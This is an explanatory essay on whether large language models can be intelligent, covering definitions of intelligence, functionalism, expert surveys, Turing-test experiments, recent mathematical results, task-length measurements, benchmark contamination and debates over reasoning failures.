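# Can large language models be intelligent? The arguments that they are and the arguments that they never could be

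## What does it mean to ask whether a language model is intelligent?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is usually a word or part of a word. LLMs are the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write computer programs and solve mathematical problems. Philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and linguists disagree about whether these systems are intelligent. Some hold that no LLM could ever be intelligent, and some hold that no digital computer could.

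The dispute is older than language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with Descartes, who found it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose proposal gave artificial intelligence its name, started from the opposite conjecture, that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender calls that assumption unfounded. In much of the argument since Dartmouth, the two sides have meant different things by "intelligent" and by "cannot".

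### How a language model works

Software first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer, whose distinctive operation is attention. In each layer, attention updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance in the context. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner, attention lets a model connect "it" with "class". A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again.

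The model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start at random values, control what its layers do. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each next token given the ones before it, written P(token i | token 1, …, token i−1). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A pass through a corpus of often trillions of words produces a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

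Developers then train the base model further. They show it examples of requests with good responses, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from a second network trained on people's rankings, or from an automatic check that a mathematical result is right or that a program runs. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for high-scoring answers rather than for predicting the next word of a human text, so even an answer that nobody has written before can get the highest score. This is one reason Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because pretraining rewarded a model for predicting tokens, the finished model only predicts tokens.

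A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. It can spread the work over many tokens by writing a chain of thought, intermediate text that it draws on for its answer, much as a person uses scratch paper. A model can also run as an agent, in which a surrounding program carries out commands that the model writes, such as a web search or a test of some code, and appends the results to the text so that the model's next output depends on them. "The language model" may therefore mean the base model, the finished chatbot or the whole agent with its tools. Showing that a pure text predictor lacks some ability does not establish that an agent built around it lacks that ability too.

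### Four senses of "intelligent"

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question whether machines can think, which he considered too vague, with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this approach, a machine that does well enough has shown all that anyone could fairly ask of it. Turing's proposal judges machines by their behavior, as people judge each other, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly.

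LLMs now pass short controlled versions of the Turing test, but the dispute continues. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes three reactions. Some people infer that the models think, some accept that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and some deny that any model has passed. The AI researcher François Chollet objects, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that the test leaves the measurement of intelligence to human judges who have no clear definition of it themselves. He also reads Turing's game as largely a device in a philosophical argument, which later researchers mistook for a goal.

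A more exact proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They drew the common features out of many definitions by psychologists and arrived at this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

The agent, π, is any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit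 description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their sample environments is a betting game on how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a better player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. A high Υ requires this kind of adjustment across an enormous variety of environments.

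The environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many to add up. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish, so nobody can calculate an LLM's exact Υ. The formula is still useful because it makes clear that, on a performance view, intelligence comes in degrees and an agent's material and inner workings don't count toward its score.

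Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. He thinks performance is the wrong measure because engineers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that skill is then little guide to how the system would cope with something new. His formula gives a system credit for mastering tasks that demand a lot of generalisation, and divides that credit by the system's priors (what it had at the start) plus its experience. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and practise unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent by this definition.

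This explains why skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general abilities to learn it, whereas a chess program's strength is evidence of its programmers' intelligence. To test his idea, Chollet designed ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles that require only basic notions of objects, goals, number and geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle, and that performance definitions carry the opposite risk, since existing systems may satisfy them too easily.

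To apply Chollet's definition to an LLM, we have to decide what the learner is. In his scheme, the intelligent system is whatever does the learning, and the fixed program that results is a "skill program". If the learner is the training procedure, which uses trillions of words, it looks very inefficient compared with a child. But a finished model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In that case the model is the learner, and its training counts as prior knowledge.

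Many critics think intelligence lies in the understanding behind a performance. A reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, replying to the post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, pointed out that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any typed exchange, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The reader argued that people credit each other with intelligence because they have good reason to think that others produce their answers in a similar way, and that they have no such reason with a computer. John Searle makes a similar point about meaning with his Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

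The difficulty for this view is saying what understanding is. Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, complains that experts who deny that machines attach meaning to words offer little insight into how people do it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, which shows in systematic generalisation and multistep reasoning, from the experiential understanding of a creature with a body and a continuing inner state. According to the paper, current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but no experiential understanding. Careful tests ought to detect any understanding that affects what a system can do, and requiring a kind that has no such effect comes close to requiring consciousness.

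The verdict on a particular system can change completely from one definition to the next:

| | Passes for human in conversation | Succeeds across many environments | Learns new skills efficiently | Understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | Almost none | Learns nothing | No |
| Chess engine | No | Very few | Not beyond chess | Usually denied |
| Six-year-old child | Yes, as a child | Many, and more each year | Yes, very | Yes |
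| Current LLM | Yes, in short tests | Many, if text or tools suffice | Disputed | Disputed |

Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it. Children are a difficult case for the view that intelligence is performance on tasks. An LLM would beat a six-year-old in nearly any written exam, but few people would call the child less intelligent without first asking how much practice each had.

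### General intelligence, consciousness and moral status

General intelligence is competence across most kinds of cognitive task at roughly the human level, and a machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Something can be intelligent without it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) cites New Caledonian crows that make hooked tools to catch insects and chimpanzees that improve a tool step by step until it has the shape they need. Neither animal could do many human cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract. Evidence that an LLM falls short of AGI is therefore not enough to show that it has no intelligence.

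Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question. To be conscious is to have subjective experiences, and neither Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence nor Chollet's includes experience. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that they would exist by 2100.

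Moral status is also different from intelligence. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, and a newborn baby has it despite being able to solve hardly any problems. The two are easy to confuse in debate. Another commenter on Leiter Reports reasoned that people care about machine intelligence because they must decide how to treat machines, that society will find it convenient to deny machines rights, and that LLMs are therefore not humanly intelligent. Even if society did decide that way, we would learn nothing from that decision about what the models can do or understand.

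### Functionalism

Many arguments about machine minds assume or reject functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how its states work together, not on what it is made of. For a functionalist, believing that it is raining means being in a state that typically results from seeing rain or hearing about it and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. On this view, anything whose states are related in this way has the belief, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The claim that the same thinking could run on different materials is called substrate independence.

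Unlike Turing's approach, with which it is easily confused, functionalism gives weight to what happens inside a system. A functionalist can deny that a look-up table thinks, however well it converses, and can deny that LLMs think if their internal organisation turns out to be wrong for it. But a functionalist cannot dismiss LLMs just because they run on chips. One can also be a functionalist about intelligence but not about consciousness, and hold that a computer could reason without feeling anything. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) records that the philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and accepted conscious AI as possible in principle, though he warned that machines built to pass for people would damage trust in society.

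### Four strengths of "cannot"

A person who says that a language model cannot be intelligent may mean that an intelligent machine is a contradiction in terms, like a married bachelor. This would follow, for example, from a definition on which only living things are intelligent. No experiment could then count against the claim, but it would be a claim about the meaning of a word, and someone who uses the word differently need not accept it.

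Or the claim may be that it is physically impossible to build an intelligent artefact out of any material. This is hard to defend because brains are physical systems. Anyone who defends it has to explain why matter can grow into an intelligent thing but nobody could ever assemble one.

More often, the objection is specifically to digital computers. Perhaps brains do something that no algorithm can reproduce, or perhaps running an algorithm never amounts to understanding. Either argument would still allow other machines to be intelligent, such as one grown from living cells. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could not simulate the physical universe. Bender objects that the Dartmouth organisers never supported their assumption that learning and intelligence are computable. These remarks are compatible, and neither comes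 close to proving that intelligence is or is not computable.

The narrowest version of the question is about transformers trained on text. For these, mathematicians can prove bounds on what a network of a given design can compute. Millière and Buckner note that these bounds hold in the absence of certain changes to the architecture or to how the model produces its answer, such as the use of a chain of thought.

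If no machine could be intelligent, then no digital computer could be, and neither could any transformer. But a theorem about transformers would not apply to other programs, nor would a proof about programs apply to analog or biological machines. The failures of present models are not strong enough evidence for any of these arguments, because a limit in principle is one that more data, computing power or engineering could not remove.

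Arguments can also switch from one sense of intelligence to another. A proof that digital computers never understand anything would not limit the rewards they could collect in Legg and Hutter's environments, or the scientific and commercial work they could do. Conversely, a proof that transformers fail at certain computations would not show that they understand nothing, because people fail at many computations too.

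### Who holds which view

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current LLMs have human-level general intelligence. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini commented on Leiter Reports that this had been true for more than two years. A larger group thinks that LLMs are not yet intelligent in this sense, or that getting there will require a different approach. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his colleagues of mistaking benchmark scores for robust, flexible competence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that current LLMs are intelligent at all, because he defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks AGI is possible within five years. The Decoder reported both views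 in May 2026 in *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Others argue that LLMs could never be intelligent. Searle held that running a program is not enough for understanding, the physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight is not computable, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no mathematical model can capture human intelligence.

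Loakman and Lin published the newest survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, in November 2026, using responses from 2025. They asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, whether AI systems are or will become capable of thought and of consciousness. About half of all respondents strongly rejected both ideas. Thought and consciousness are not quite the same as intelligence, however, and the latest survey with a direct question about intelligence is slightly older.

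In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers on this question between November 2024 and January 2025. About 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems with similar technology to be. Students were the career group most likely to agree, at about 56%, while about 77% of senior researchers and 86% of computational linguists disagreed. Given a list of living things and machines, respondents called LLMs intelligent less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

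The survey suggests that people disagree more about what language models can do than about what intelligence is. More than 80% of respondents chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as marks of intelligence, with no significant differences between fields. They were divided over whether the models had these abilities, with between 54% and 59% thinking that the models lacked each one. The respondents were volunteers, mostly Western academics, and they were judging the models of late 2024, so we can infer little from their answers about how they would judge today's much stronger systems.

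Doubting that LLMs can be intelligent is also different from doubting that any machine can be. In a 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported by TechSpot, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But in 2023, another team asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about machines in general, not LLMs specifically. Their combined forecast gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2047, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

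## What do the successes and failures of current models show?

### The same evidence as for other people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They concede that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, but they think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite being good at arithmetic. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say, how they behave and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and we grow more confident as the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues ask us to judge machines in the same way.

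They look for breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each field. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the authors' university, a generally intelligent system may make mistakes, as people do, and need not master every field, work like a human brain or be smarter than people. It may also lack abilities that other creatures have. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and people's inability to do so doesn't count against their intelligence.

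In February 2026 Chen and colleagues sorted their evidence into three tiers and held that the leading models had reached the first two. A system reaches the Turing-test tier if it has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues saw no reason to demand this third tier of a machine, since very few people ever reach it.

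*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an earlier essay in Noema, made a similar claim about weaker models. It compared them to ENIAC, a 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though today's computers far exceed its speed, memory and reliability.

The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best explains all the available evidence. Probability theory gives a sharper version. Let A be the hypothesis that a system has a certain ability, and let E be a result such as a high exam score. Then

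P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = P(A) / P(not A) × P(E | A) / P(E | not A).

The left side is the odds that the system has the ability, given the result. The first ratio on the right is the odds before anyone saw the result. The second is the probability of the result if the system has the ability, divided by its probability if the system lacks it. A success is therefore strong evidence only if a system without the ability would probably have failed, and a failure is strong evidence only if a system with the ability would probably have succeeded.

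The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to giving people and machines the same starting odds of being intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he notes that a glance is usually enough to tell that something in a shop is real fruit, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours, whereas engineers built LLMs out of human text. Maudlin goes further and argues that no output could be enough by itself to show intelligence, because a vast look-up table could produce the same output. Lower starting odds alone would mean only that a machine needs more evidence than a person does.

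Critics also object that a child learns a concept from a few examples while an LLM needs enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is a good answer if intelligence is performance, but the objection stands if intelligence is efficiency in learning, as Chollet defines it, because the faster learner is then the more intelligent of the two.

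### The Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025) tested the first tier directly in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They ran two randomised experiments, one with students at UC San Diego and one with people recruited online. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the machine about half the time.

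When GPT-4.5's prompt told it to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual human. LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same prompt, was chosen 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. For comparison, the researchers also tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which interrogators chose 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which they chose 21% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports similar results from a separate experiment with 15-minute conversations.

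Quattrociocchi and colleagues are not impressed by Turing tests, and point out that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed one years ago through conversational tricks and the gullibility of its judges. Gullibility does not explain Jones and Bergen's result well, because the same interrogators rejected ELIZA more than three-quarters of the time. But the test does not measure general ability, since GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA in the same study, even though it can write programs and explain physics and ELIZA can do neither.

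Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is. The models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by displaying knowledge. They also depended on a persona prompt that told them how to behave. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time and LLaMa 38%. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can keep up an ordinary conversation, which is all the first tier requires, but it provides little evidence about the other two tiers.

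### Open problems in mathematics

The evidence in the third tier has changed a great deal since Chen and colleagues wrote. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* recounts how a model from OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry in May 2026. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. In September OpenAI's technology was key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites Alpöge's Lean version of a more general form of the hypothesis. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a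 proof. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The Jacobian conjecture is the easiest of these to explain. It concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another point by formulas built from addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's derivatives, equals 1 everywhere, so the map does not crush or fold the space around any point. Another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes it by returning every point to where it started. The conjecture stated that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

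Several respected mathematicians believed they had proved the conjecture, but others found a subtle error in each proof. The counterexample is a formula short enough for a single social media post. It has a constant determinant but sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that the counterexample refutes the conjecture in every dimension above two and leaves the original two-dimensional version open.

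The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that this result did not change his view of what AI can do, because there are a great many polynomials and checking them is hard for people but not for machines. His caution is fair, since a counterexample that takes minutes to verify may come from a long search with little insight. But mathematicians had had computers for decades without finding this formula by trying polynomials one after another, so something had to narrow the search.

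Blumberg's explanation does not fit the invariant subspace problem, which Claude settled in December 2026. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The problem concerns bounded linear operators on ℓ², a space whose points are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Such an operator turns each list into another by a rule that respects addition and scaling and never increases that sum by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves anything out of it. In a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, every operator has an invariant line, because there is always some line on which it just multiplies every point by the same complex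 number, possibly zero.

In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. The shift operator, which puts a zero at the front of a list and moves everything else along one place, has none, but it does have a larger invariant subspace, the set of all lists that begin with zero. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

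Claude built an operator that has none, and the proof checkers confirmed this result. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction uses nilpotent operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Applying a nilpotent operator enough times turns every vector into zero. Small perturbations link the stages so that the sequence approaches a single operator on ℓ².

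Every finite stage has invariant subspaces, and the construction has to ensure that none survives in the limit. If we apply the finished operator repeatedly to any non-zero list and combine the results, we can get as close as we like to every other list in the space. This is a statement about infinitely many lists, so it needed a proof, and no search through candidates could establish it. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples of this kind on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s. The new step was finding one in a Hilbert space such as ℓ², where the geometry is much more regular.

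Earlier AI results in mathematics were smaller, such as solutions to some of Erdős's problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, wrote that these solutions mainly showed an ability to search, recombine and iterate over existing techniques quickly, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. The second point does not apply to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the coming century, or to the Riemann hypothesis, which carries a million-dollar prize.

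The first part is harder to assess, because human mathematicians also recombine existing techniques. Anyone who uses this point against LLMs has to say what would make a proof more than recombination, and then check that famous human proofs meet that standard. The objection that models need people to choose their problems is stronger, since people posed all of these questions and Alpöge worked alongside Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. But we don't usually think a mathematician is unintelligent because a supervisor suggested the problem.

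### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, tries to measure how long a task can get before a model fails at it. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record or estimate how long each one takes a skilled person. They work out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and call it the model's time horizon.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the increase from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes at the end of 2024 and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set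 of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier that year Quattrociocchi and colleagues had listed trouble with long-horizon reasoning among the main shortcomings of LLMs, but at least in software this shortcoming is shrinking quickly.

The exact figures are uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low standard, that the horizons are much shorter at 80%, and that these results don't show whether a model could watch a new film and discuss its plot sensibly. He also thinks that much of the recent gain comes from code interpreters and other tools around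 the model. If so, the time horizon measures what the model and its tools can do together rather than what the network can do alone.

Lee worries that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In an office, the goal may change halfway through, other people have to agree, and nobody may be sure afterwards whether the work was any good. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that models handled much shorter tasks in real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

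Quattrociocchi and colleagues add economic evidence, including economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence may produce profitability but does not consist of it. That is true, but messy work is also cognitive work, so a definition based on almost all cognitive tasks has to include it.

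### What contamination can explain

Much of the evidence for the expert tier comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that are scored automatically. In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high scores on such tests reflect increasingly good statistical approximation, and that Chen and colleagues have redefined AGI to make the scores sufficient. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), makes the related complaint that the *Nature* article slips from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors want to keep an older meaning, flexible and robust competence in unfamiliar conditions, and they cite Legg and Hutter for it. The citation is awkward because they also object to judging intelligence by behaviour, and Legg and Hutter's measure counts only performance. But they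 can fairly draw on Legg and Hutter's demand for a wider range of environments than any benchmark provides.

Their more concrete charge is that models do well on tests because developers have trained them on the test questions or on very similar material. Researchers call this contamination. In the formula above, contamination raises P(E | not A), the chance of a high score without the ability. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) collect evidence of it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* to support their larger thesis that human-level machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. In one study they cite, researchers hid the wrong options of multiple-choice questions and commercial models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in the models' training data. A review of 55 studies found no reliable way to detect all forms of contamination.

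Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some of the tests rejected programs that worked. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

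Remembering answers makes a model's score too high, while tests that reject correct programs make it too low. The audit looked specifically at problems that a model had been failing. It is therefore a good reason to distrust SWE-bench Verified as a measure, but it does not show that the models were worse programmers than their scores suggested. A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, used private code to limit contamination, and leading models scored only about 23% when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith note that its problems were also longer and harder, which accounts for some of the drop.

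Contamination is a serious explanation for high scores on any fixed set of questions that has been online for a while, including many of the tests that people cite for PhD-level knowledge. Models can also score well without the tested ability in other ways. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention medical benchmarks on which models stayed accurate when researchers removed information needed for the answer, which means the models were not reaching those answers by diagnosing.

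But a proof of an open problem cannot come from a leaked answer, because nobody had one. The training data contained earlier work on the subject, but mathematicians use earlier work too. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so memorised solutions are also a poor explanation for the models that solved five out of six in 2025. GPT-4.5 could not have memorised its half of a live conversation with a stranger either, though its training on human conversation must have helped it to imitate one. Memorisation may explain part of the time-horizon results, since a programming task can be new as a whole and still consist largely of familiar parts. Without any public benchmarks, we would still have strong evidence of ability in mathematics and good evidence in programming, but much less for some other parts of the expert tier.

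### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made the best-known argument from the models' failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models, LLMs that write a long chain of thought before they answer. To avoid contaminated benchmarks, they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Another was River Crossing, in which several pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together.

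Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on somewhat harder ones. Past a certain difficulty, neither kind solved any. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit, and giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models had no general ability to reason.

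A reply soon followed, titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Blackman (2025), in *Anthropic fires back*, reports that its listed authors were Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, and the model Claude Opus. Lawsen later explained the exercise as a joke, but its objections are serious enough to consider. One is that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted these puzzles as failures by the models. Another objection is that the longer solutions did not fit within the models' output limits.

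We can check the second objection by counting moves. To move n discs, a player has to move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs onto it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2^n − 1. In the table, we assume that each move takes ten tokens to write. The last column shows how often a solver would get every move right if it had an independent 99% chance of getting each one right.

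| Discs | Moves (2^n − 1) | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | About 1 in 29,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically none |

Models in the study could write about 64,000 tokens. The list of moves for 15 discs would have been five times that long, so failing to write it is not evidence about their ability to reason. But output limits don't explain why the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the list would have taken up less than a fifth of the space.

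Small errors might explain the sudden collapse in scores on the Tower of Hanoi. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will usually solve the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with ten, which takes 1,023. The score can therefore collapse even if the underlying skill does not. People would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves if they had to recite them without a board. According to the reply, models did well on the 15-disc puzzle when they could write a short program that prints the moves, which suggests that their difficulty was in listing every move rather than in working out the procedure.

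Shojaee and colleagues also reported stronger evidence than the collapse. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The researchers suspected that the model had seen many more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training. If its reasoning were fully general, familiarity should not have made such a large difference. This is evidence that the models of early 2025 relied heavily on patterns they had seen in training, but that conclusion should not be extended to models that can complete a day's programming or refute the Jacobian conjecture.

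### When a failure shows that an ability is missing

In 2024 it became popular to ask chatbots how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". Many answered two instead of three, which seemed absurd for systems that could write a sonnet. An LLM receives text as tokens rather than letters, and "strawberry" may reach it as "str", "aw" and "berry". The input doesn't show how these tokens are spelled, so the model can only know which letters they contain if it learned this from its training text. Counting is much easier if the model first writes the word with a space after each letter, because each letter then becomes its own token.

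Linguists describe such cases using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what someone knows or is able to do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion, when they may be tired or have too much to remember. A fluent speaker of English who loses track of a sentence with five nested clauses still knows the grammar. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that tests can overstate or understate competence. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was responding to unintended cues from people. Someone who can't see the exam paper properly may do badly despite knowing the material.

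The distinction can be abused, since a defender of the models could attribute every failure to performance. Anyone who explains a failure this way should name the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. The explanation passes this test for letter counting and, for the most part, for the Tower of Hanoi, if we let the model write a program. If a model still fails after we rephrase the question, give it more time and remove every obstacle we can think of, we can reasonably conclude that it lacks the ability.

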